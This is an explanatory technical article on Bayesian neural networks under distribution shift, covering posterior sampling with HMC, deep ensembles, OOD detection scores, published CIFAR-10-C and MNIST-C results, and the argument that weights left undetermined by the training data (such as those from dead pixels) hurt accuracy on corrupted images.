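# Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar data: failures of generalisation and the sensitivity of detection to the prior

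## Bayesian neural networks and their two jobs on unfamiliar data

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten classes. Its weights, of which there can be millions, are adjustable numbers that determine which output each input produces. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits a set of labelled examples. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction is an average over many settings. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, count work by MacKay and Neal in the 1990s among the notable early studies of BNNs.

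Much of the later interest in BNNs concerns inputs unlike the training data. Researchers hoped that a BNN would make more accurate predictions on such inputs than an ordinary network, and that its uncertainty would rise when an input was too unfamiliar for any prediction to be useful.

### The posterior and the model average

Let $w$ stand for all the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The weight prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before any data come in. The likelihood $p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the label that really belongs to $x_i$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights in the light of the training data:

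$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(w)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)}{\int p(w')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w')\,dw'}$$

The denominator is the same for every weight setting and only scales the posterior to a total probability of one. A setting therefore has high posterior density if it fits the labels and had reasonable density under the prior. Where the data constrain the weights, the posterior is narrower than the prior, which is called posterior contraction.

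For a new input $x$, the prediction is the Bayesian model average (BMA):

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all its possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. According to *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), this averaging distinguishes a Bayesian approach more than the prior or Bayes' rule does.

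Standard training can use the same posterior and keep only its highest point, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution:

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)\big]$$

If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\log p(w)$ equals $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. This term penalises large weights, and practitioners call it weight decay. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) note in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the penalty drives any weight that does not improve the fit towards zero.

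The difference between the BMA and the MAP prediction depends on the shape of the posterior. If nearly all the probability is in one narrow peak, and the predictions hardly vary within it, the two are nearly the same. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks are far from this case, because they have so many weights relative to the data that very different settings fit the examples about equally well. Averaging should then make the most difference.

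A deep ensemble is a way to average predictions with less computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks (five by default) on the full training set, each from its own random starting weights and with the examples in random order. They then took an equally weighted average of the class probabilities. They offered this as a non-Bayesian alternative to BNNs. Wilson and Izmailov reject the label "non-Bayesian". They argue that each member lands in a different region of high posterior density, and that because predictions differ more between regions than within one, a few members can approximate the BMA integral better than many samples from a single region.

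### Approximating the posterior

For a neural network nobody can compute the BMA integral exactly. Most methods replace it with an average over $M$ weight settings:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

The methods differ in where the $w_m$ come from.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws posterior samples by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior density. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. The accepted points approach true posterior samples as the run gets longer. HMC requires an enormous amount of computation because every small step needs a gradient over the entire training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread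 the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They proposed HMC as a tool for studying the posterior and explicitly not for practical use.

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. One picks a convenient family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts its parameters to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which measures the mismatch between $q$ and the posterior $p$. In mean-field variational inference (MFVI), $q$ is a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent, so training only has to find a mean and a variance for each weight. Wilson and Izmailov compared MFVI and an ensemble of 50 networks with a near-exact reference, built from 200 HMC runs, on a small regression problem. The ensemble came close to the reference, but MFVI was far too confident in the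 gaps between clusters of data points.

It is less clear whether the independence assumption itself is the cause. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) reports that, under mild conditions, a network with three sufficiently wide layers and independent distributions on its weights can represent any distribution over predictions. An optimiser may still fail to find the weight distributions that do this.

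Gal and Ghahramani proposed dropout at test time, which needs the least computation of the common methods. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. If it stays on at test time, repeated passes over one input give varying predictions, which can be averaged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that this should be interpreted as Bayesian, at least when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation of a posterior has to depend on those data.

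### The default prior

The usual weight prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and a shared variance. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, call it the de facto standard and find it troubling that researchers so rarely consider anything else. Convenience explains much of its popularity. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) cites the Gaussian's mathematical properties and its simple logarithm, and adds that individual weights have no intuitive interpretation. Researchers therefore rarely have beliefs about particular weights that a more elaborate prior could express.

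There is also a more principled defence of vague weight priors. A weight prior affects predictions only through the function-space prior, the distribution over input-output functions that it implies together with the architecture. On this view, modellers can build their knowledge into the architecture and leave the weight prior vague. In support, Wilson and Izmailov drew the weights of a small convolutional network from a Gaussian and found that, before training, its outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same handwritten digit than for images of different digits.

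One argument against the default standard Gaussian prior is that it is far from uninformative. Fortuin (2021) stresses in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* that in very high dimensions almost all of its mass lies in a thin spherical shell. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues also found that ordinary training produced weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian in fully connected networks, and correlated neighbouring weights within filters in convolutional networks. Both findings are evidence against the default as a description of good weights, but they provide little evidence about how a network will behave far from its training data.

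### Predicting shifted inputs and flagging them

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)=p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y)=p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

A camera that drifts out of focus produces a different range of images, but the correct label for a photo of a dog is still "dog". Labelling such images correctly is out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, and accuracy is its natural measure.

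OOD detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, has no correct class for an apple, so the only useful response is to flag it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests both jobs in one benchmark. The ideal system labels the blurred dog correctly without flagging it, and flags an object of an unknown class. All the detectors of the time struggled when the test set contained both kinds of image. A system whose uncertainty grows with any change in the image would flag the blurred dog too.

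Some definitions of unfamiliar data don't depend on class. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, count as OOD any input that is improbable under the training distribution or lies outside its support, and they point out that no universal mathematical definition exists. By their definition, a badly blurred image of a dog may well be OOD.

### Kinds of uncertainty and detection scores

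A network's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a smudged digit may be either a 1 or a 7, and more training examples will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty is about which function is right, and more data could reduce it. A BNN represents epistemic uncertainty through the spread of its posterior.

A detector computes a score for each input and flags those above some threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the top class probability, with a low value as the sign of an unfamiliar input. Another common score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Both mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Model disagreement, the spread of predictions across posterior samples,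 is meant to isolate the epistemic part. One way to measure it is to subtract the average entropy of the single predictions $p_m$ from the entropy $H$ of their average $\bar p$:

$$\text{disagreement}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Suppose there are two classes and three posterior samples, each of which gives a probability for the first class. Entropies are in bits, so an even split between the two classes has an entropy of 1.

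| Input | Three samples | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two inputs have the same average prediction, so neither the top class probability nor the entropy can distinguish them. Disagreement between the samples can, because the samples conflict on the unfamiliar input but all give the same even odds on the ambiguous one. If the ambiguous input is a smudged digit of a known class, a detector based on entropy raises a false alarm. But disagreement would miss a truly foreign input if all three samples happened to give 0.50 on it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider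 the confusion of high uncertainty with unfamiliarity a basic flaw of uncertainty-based detectors that representing epistemic uncertainty does not repair.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Because the AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, it can be high even when the classifier is badly overconfident. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned it a top class probability of 91% on average, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits mostly scored higher. An AUROC is also hard to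 interpret without knowing which two datasets were compared. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 61% against weblog sentences, which resemble newspaper prose much more than noise resembles a digit.

A detector in use needs a fixed threshold, so researchers often report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their rate is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats familiar inputs as the positives, so its rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change this rate considerably.

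### Why averaging should help with both jobs

BNNs are expected to help on unfamiliar data because they average the predictions of many networks. Weight settings with high posterior probability all fit the training examples, so their predictions must largely agree there. Away from those examples, the training data doesn't force the predictions to agree, and they should diverge. This disagreement can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. It should also make the averaged prediction less confident where a single network would be confidently wrong, and since different networks make different mistakes, some of the errors should cancel.

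By 2020 there was evidence that Bayesian neural networks could predict accurately on unfamiliar data, though it came from approximations to them. Wilson and Izmailov averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks and random variations around each one. They tested this average on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On heavily corrupted images, it gave the correct labels a clearly higher likelihood than a plain deep ensemble did.

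The argument's second step is weak. The functions' agreement on the training data follows from the likelihood, but their disagreement elsewhere does not, because the formula for the posterior contains only training inputs. What the surviving functions do at other points depends on the prior. For this reason, D'Angelo and Henning dispute that Bayesian uncertainty must be high on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned in 2016 that even an exact BMA is not guaranteed to be robust when the domain shifts. Five years later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled the posterior with HMC and found that their networks detected unfamiliar inputs well but generalised surprisingly poorly to shifted ones.

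## Accuracy on shifted data when the posterior is sampled accurately

Early evidence that BNNs predict well on shifted data is hard to interpret because it came from approximations to the exact model average. An approximation may do well on blurred photographs because it resembles the exact average or because it differs from it. HMC comes much closer to the exact average, and most of what researchers know about its accuracy under shift comes from two 2021 papers.

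### A ResNet-20 on corrupted photographs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used HMC to sample the weights of a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, given the CIFAR-10 training images. Batch normalisation rescales the signals for one image using the other images in its batch, which makes the likelihood of one example depend on the others, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also replaced the usual ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, with a smooth alternative, because HMC then accepted more of its proposed samples.

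Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5, and this number also fixed how far HMC's simulated particle travelled for each sample. If the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle would swing back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. A quarter of a period would then take it to a fresh sample, independent of its starting point. The authors therefore set the length of the path to

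$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}=\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 0.702$$

With a step size of $10^{-5}$, this came to 70,248 steps per sample. The real posterior is not a spherical Gaussian, but most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, which supports the choice of scale.

The study used three chains, which are independent runs from different random starting weights. The first 50 samples of each chain were discarded and the next 240 kept, so the Bayesian model average covered 720 networks. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network in the same study.

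They compared the BNN with a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a deep ensemble of 50 such networks, MFVI, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD is a sampler that needs less computation than HMC because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples and omits HMC's accept-or-reject step. For shifted data, they used 16 kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10-C, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

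| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 18.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 11.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 |
| MFVI | 86.5 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 12.4 |

HMC was the most accurate of these methods on ordinary images but had the lowest average accuracy on corrupted ones. Its last place is uncertain, because it averaged only 0.1 points below the single network and the results of both varied by more than that between runs. The single network was clearly more accurate only when the corruption was severe. There is much stronger evidence that HMC lost its whole six-point lead over the single network and ended up six points behind the ensemble.

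The BNN did much worse on some corruptions than its average over all 16 suggests. On images with the most severe pixelation, which replaces fine detail with coarse blocks, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the MAP solution. On clean images, the BNN had been more than five percentage points more accurate than MAP.

The poor accuracy arises partly because the sampled networks are individually weak. In a smaller experiment, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits. At a noise level where an SGD network labelled nearly 60% of the digits correctly, a single HMC sample labelled only around 20% correctly. On clean images, averaging makes up for this weakness, and the BMA does as well as SGD or better, but under heavy noise averaging was not enough. Changing the scale of the prior did not close the gap either.

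### Smaller networks and other kinds of shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace this result to weights that the training data leave undetermined. They first tested how general the result was, using two networks small enough to sample in a few hours. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 270,000 weights. The other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each BNN came from a single HMC chain of 100 samples, of which they discarded the first ten. The baselines were a MAP solution and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They tried both a Gaussian prior and a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, and reported results for the best scale they found for each, so a badly scaled prior is unlikely to explain the results below.

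MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-C is a corrupted version of its test set. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the fully connected network, with a Gaussian prior for the BNN. The last column comes from a much larger set of HMC samples and is relevant to convergence, discussed below.

| Test images | MAP | BNN, 100 samples | BNN, 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
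| Clean | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | not reported |

The BNN and the MAP solution are almost equally accurate on clean digits. Gaussian noise lowers the MAP solution's accuracy by 28 points and the BNN's by 55. But the BNN is only four or five points behind on motion blur, and it is slightly ahead on the stripe corruption.

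The convolutional network did even worse on some corruptions. On brightness and fog, the BNN with a Laplace prior fell to the level of random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The BNN was most competitive when the corruption sheared, rotated, rescaled or moved the digit.

The CIFAR-10-C experiments used 18 corruptions and focused on the second-highest severity. The small convolutional BNN beat the deep ensemble on clean photographs but did worse than even a single MAP solution on most of the corruptions, including all four kinds of added noise. Blur and noise were also the worst cases for the ResNet-20, which is some evidence that the problem is not limited to small networks.

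Corruptions are artificial, so the authors also tested networks on images from another source. They applied the networks trained on MNIST to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, which they cropped and converted to greyscale. The fully connected networks all performed about equally. Among the convolutional networks, the BNNs were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than either MAP or the ensemble. The authors also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, another set of natural photographs, which shares nine classes with CIFAR-10. The BNN was more accurate than MAP but much less accurate than the ensemble.

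The BNN did fairly well on Shift-MNIST, where ten pixels in each training image reveal the correct digit. This clue is missing at test time, so a network that has learned to rely on it will fail. The convolutional BNN reached 64% accuracy, against 49% for MAP and 73% for the ensemble. With the fully connected network, the BNN reached 91%, against 89% for both baselines. An accurately sampled BNN is therefore not always less accurate than an ordinarily trained network on shifted data. It is much less accurate mainly under added noise, some kinds of blur, changes in brightness, and the move from handwritten digits to house numbers.

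### Whether the samplers had converged

If the HMC chains had stopped too early, the lost accuracy could be a fault of the sampler and not of Bayesian inference.

One way to check is to compare chains that started from different weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a statistic called $\hat R$. Take any single quantity, such as the probability of "dog" for one test image. Let $W$ be its average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. For $M$ chains of $N$ samples, their formula simplifies to

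$$\hat R=\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}$$

$\hat R$ is close to 1 when all the chains explore the same range of values, because their means nearly coincide, and larger when the chains are stuck in different places. For three chains of 240 samples, an $\hat R$ of 1.1 means that $V$ is about 8% of $W$.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most of the weights did too, but some had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

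How much this matters is open to argument. Two hidden units can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the network's output, so chains can reach different weights that give the same function. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider checks on the weights uninformative for reasons like this. They are also wary of checks on predictions, which can favour misleadingly similar chains. They think BNNs still lack a good convergence test.

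The $\hat R$ values for predictions come from clean images, but the dispute is about corrupted ones. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also compared the predictions of one chain with the average of the other two on both kinds of image. The predicted classes matched for 94% of the clean images and 86% of the corrupted ones, so the chains disagreed more under corruption. Their accuracy still varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points across the three chains, compared with a gap of six points between HMC and the deep ensemble. Luck with a particular chain cannot explain a gap of that size. A region of the posterior that all three chains missed could explain it, and the authors concede that one can never rule this out.

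For the smaller networks, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested whether 100 samples were enough by comparing them with 1,200. The larger number raised accuracy by about one point or less on most corruptions and by three points on the stripe (table above). On brightness, where the BNN trailed MAP by 28 points, the extra samples recovered one point. The comparison rules out error from averaging too few samples, at least for the corruptions they included, but it would not reveal a part of the posterior that the sampler never reached.

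Such unexplored regions are a greater worry in the second paper, because each of its BNNs came from one chain. There is some evidence that a single chain can be enough. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one on ordinary test data. In a regression example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs from different random starting points did not considerably improve on a single run, either in the size of the errors or in how often the predicted intervals contained the true value. Neither comparison measured accuracy on corrupted images.

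The evidence that the loss is not a simple sampling failure is therefore good but incomplete. The loss appeared in every ResNet-20 chain and in different, much smaller networks, where more samples barely reduced it.

### Whether a BNN should classify shifted images at all

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues consider an objection to calling poor accuracy on shifted data a failure. People sometimes present BNNs as a way to improve only uncertainty estimates, even if accuracy falls somewhat. On this view, a BNN succeeds if its output indicates that a pixelated photograph is unfamiliar, and it need not also identify the object.

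They reply that a pixelated dog is still clearly recognisable as a dog, so a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to near-ignorance about an input that is only slightly unusual. They also deny that a method must do one of the two tasks at the expense of the other, since deep ensembles do better than MAP at both.

There were also two reasons to expect the BNN to do well on shifted data. First, it was more accurate than MAP on clean data, and Miller and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy on ordinary data usually correlates strongly with its accuracy on related, shifted data. Second, approximate Bayesian methods had improved on MAP under shift, so it was reasonable to expect a closer approximation to the posterior to do better still, but it did worse.

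The objection is also testable, because it implies that the BNN's probabilities should remain good even when its top choice is wrong. The authors used two measures. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it penalises confident errors heavily. The expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time on images it labels with 80% confidence.

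For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C, the BNN was better than MAP on average by both measures. This gives the objection some support, since the BNN gave more sensible probabilities overall even though it was less accurate than MAP on many of these images. But the deep ensemble was much better than the BNN under heavy corruption, and on the most severe impulse noise and pixelation the BNN was worse than even MAP on both measures. The results for the larger ResNet-20 support the objection less, because at the highest severity the BNN's average log-likelihood was slightly worse than that of the single SGD network.

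Good calibration does not fully make up for low accuracy. A network that is right 44% of the time and reports 44% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but most users would prefer one that is right 69% of the time and reports 69%. Low accuracy matters less where someone else can take over the flagged cases, such as a doctor who reviews uncertain scans. But a system that flags every slightly blurred scan would save the doctor little work.

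### The reach of the 2021 results and later samplers

All the tests under shift in these two papers used small images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also sampled networks for film reviews and small tables of numerical data, where HMC generally did well, but they tested these networks only on ordinary held-out data. The largest network with results under shift was the ResNet-20. For that experiment, they used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to divide the data evenly among their processors.

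Both studies also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly altered copies of the training images. Random copies would make the posterior density fluctuate from one evaluation to the next, and no clear likelihood corresponds to them. The baselines were also trained without augmentation, so the comparison is fair. But augmentation exposes a network to variations that the original images lack, so it might well change how much accuracy a BNN loses under corruption.

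No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the corruption test with full-batch HMC, for a network of any size. The amount of computation required is an obvious reason. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the best samplers still had difficulty with the many separate peaks of BNN posteriors, and that sampling took considerably longer than non-Bayesian methods even for small networks.

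A year later the outlook was more optimistic. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes roughly as long as ordinary training, provided that each chain starts from an already trained network. They also point out that the 2021 work could afford only a few chains, whereas newer methods run many short ones in parallel. Their survey of results includes much larger models:

- A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights reached 91% on CIFAR-10, against 90% for a deep ensemble.
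- A vision transformer with 22 million weights matched an ensemble's accuracy of 77% on a set of natural photographs and gave the correct labels a higher likelihood.
- A convolutional network with 73 million weights had better likelihood and calibration on CIFAR-10 than a network trained by averaging weights along the training path.
- For a language model with 8 billion weights, researchers sampled 218 million of them and improved the detection of unfamiliar text from an AUROC of 80% to 95%.

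None of these figures measures accuracy on shifted data. They show that sampling has become feasible for models far larger than those small networks, and that it can improve results on ordinary test sets, as HMC had already done in 2021.

The new samplers are also hard to read as a retest because many of them handle large datasets by estimating gradients from small batches, as SGLD does, and this can distort the distribution they sample from. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that, for their own type of sampler, the samples no longer follow the true posterior when the gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They propose a correction that rescales the noise. On one ten-dimensional test problem with correlated noise, it reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for the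 full-batch version.

This matters because SGLD was the most robust method in the first table above, while HMC was the least. Good accuracy from a mini-batch sampler on corrupted images would therefore be consistent with the 2021 results. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) introduces such a sampler and reports that it beat the baselines on CIFAR-10 and was robust on three similar test sets of natural photographs, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and STL. These results do not contradict the finding about HMC.

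Other studies reduce the computation by sampling only a small part of the network. In one experiment, *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) keeps all the weights of a pre-trained ResNet-50 fixed and adds a small Bayesian classifier with about 264,000 weights on top. Its out-of-distribution category combines shifted images (corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a third of the inputs) with images of classes that CIFAR-10 lacks.

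## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute much of the BNN's lost accuracy on shifted images to weights that have no effect on any training prediction. The training data cannot narrow the distribution of such a weight, so every posterior sample contains a random value for it. These random values are harmless on ordinary test images but reduce accuracy when a corruption switches on an input that was off throughout training.

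Earlier work described a different failure of Bayesian averaging, in which no weight setting fits the data well and the posterior contracts onto a poor one. A BNN under shift fails because its posterior contracts too little. Its architecture can represent a more robust solution, since MAP training finds one.

### Pixels that are always black

The digits in MNIST sit near the middle of the image, and many pixels near the border have intensity zero in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call these dead pixels. In a fully connected network, hidden unit $j$ of the first layer computes

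$$z_j=\phi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Big)$$

where $x^i$ is the intensity of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that pixel to the unit, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The activation function $\phi$ is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If pixel $i$ is dead, the product $x^i w_{ij}$ is zero for every training image, whatever the weight.

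Lemma 1 of their paper concerns the posterior of such a weight. Suppose that $x^i$ is zero throughout the training data and that the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of all the other weights. Then the posterior of $w_{ij}$ is the same as its prior. The proof takes one line. Let $W'$ stand for all the weights except $w_{ij}$. The likelihood does not depend on $w_{ij}$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(W\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid W')\,p(W')}{Z}\cdot p(w_{ij})$$

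where $Z$ is the constant that scales the total probability to one. The first factor does not contain $w_{ij}$, and the second is its prior. More training images of the same kind would not change this.

The MAP solution maximises the same product. This can be done for $w_{ij}$ separately from everything else, so $w_{ij}$ takes the value where the prior is highest, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. The pixel therefore has no effect on the MAP network's output at test time, however bright it becomes. The Bayesian model average instead includes networks with every value of $w_{ij}$ that the prior allows.

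### What averaging does with random weights

One might expect random weights with mean zero to cancel in the average. A constructed example shows why they do not. A ReLU unit receives a signal of 1 from the pixels that show the digit. Another 100 pixels are dead, and each of their weights has a prior variance of 1/100, the value that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for their MNIST networks. A corruption now lifts all 100 pixels from 0 to 3. This adds $3\sum w_i$ to the unit's input, a term with mean zero and variance

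$$100\times 3^2\times\tfrac{1}{100}=9$$

Across the posterior samples, the unit's input is now Gaussian with mean $\mu=1$ and standard deviation $s=3$. ReLU cuts off the negative values but keeps the large positive ones, so the average output rises. With $F$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $f$ for its density, the average is

$$\mu F(\mu/s)+s f(\mu/s)=1\times 0.631+3\times 0.377\approx 1.76$$

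The MAP network's weights from these pixels are all zero, so its output remains 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other intensities.

| New intensity of the dead pixels | Standard deviation of the unit's input | Samples in which the unit outputs zero | Average output | MAP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 37% | 1.76 | 1 |
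| 10 | 10 | 46% | 4.51 | 1 |

The average understates the disruption because each sampled network passes its own value, not the average, to the next layer. At an intensity of 3, that value is zero in over a third of the samples and far above 1 in many others, whereas the later layers were fitted to the clean signal of 1. Random noise does similar damage, since the variance depends on the sum of the squared intensities. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, as in the MNIST test, also adds a variance of about 9 in this example.

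Without the ReLU, the unit's average output would be $1+3\sum\mathrm{E}[w_i]=1$, the same as under MAP, and only the spread would grow. Bayesian linear regression behaves this way. If a test input moves by a vector $v$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, the prediction changes by $w^\top v$, which has mean zero and variance $\alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2$ under a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$ for each weight. The average prediction therefore still equals the MAP prediction while the uncertainty rises, which is a sensible response to an unfamiliar input. The two predictions also coincide in Gaussian process (GP) regression, which places a distribution directly on functions.

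Two-class linear classification is similar. Without the random term, a logistic function converts the signal of 1 into a probability of 73%. Adding the random term, with variance 9, lowers the average probability to about 61% but doesn't change the predicted class. The loss of accuracy occurs only in models that are nonlinear in their weights.

### The predicted class under a large perturbation

Proposition 1 in the same paper extends this reasoning to a whole network. Keep all other pixels fixed and give one dead pixel the intensity $c$. In a ReLU network with weights $W$, the scores for the classes are then

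$$\text{scores}=c\,g(W)+\Delta$$

Here $g(W)$ is the result of passing only the dead pixel's weights through the later layers, without biases, so it does not depend on the image. The remainder $\Delta$ does depend on the image, but it stays bounded as $c$ grows.

For regression, the average prediction changes with $c$ unless $g(W)$ averages to zero. For classification, the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Once $c$ is large enough, $c\,g(W)$ outweighs $\Delta$, and a sampled network assigns every digit image to the same class, though that class may differ between samples. In the limit, the model average depends only on how often the samples predict each class, and not on the image.

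The proof requires all the other weights to be bounded. A Gaussian allows arbitrarily large weights, so the result strictly applies to a Gaussian with its extreme tails cut off. The result also describes a limit and gives no practical estimate of how bright a pixel must be before the image stops mattering.

### Any linear dependence among the inputs

Deleting dead pixels would not remove every undetermined weight. Suppose two pixels always have the same intensity in training. A hidden unit receives $x^1w_1+x^2w_2=x^1(w_1+w_2)$ from them, so the data can determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the sum has to be 2, the pairs (1, 1), (4, −2) and (−2, 4) fit equally well. All three give 10 when both pixels have intensity 5. If a corruption raises the second pixel to 6, they give 11, 8 and 14. MAP picks (1, 1) because it has the smallest sum of squared weights, while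 the BNN averages over all such pairs.

Proposition 2 covers every case in which the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear equation $\sum_i c_i x^i=c_0$. Geometrically, the inputs then lie in a flat subspace of the space of all possible images. The proof turns this case into that of a dead pixel by rotating the coordinates:

1. Append a constant 1 to every input, so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight. After rescaling, the equation becomes $x^\top c=0$ for a vector $c$ of length one.
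2. Choose perpendicular axes of length one, with $c$ as the first, and put them in the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Because $VV^\top=I$, the first layer computes $xW^1=(xV)(V^\top W^1)$. This is the same network with rotated inputs $xV$ and rotated weights $V^\top W^1$.
4. The first rotated input is $x^\top c$, which is zero for every training example, like a dead pixel.
5. The rotated weights have the same independent Gaussian prior as the original ones, because rotation does not change a spherical Gaussian.

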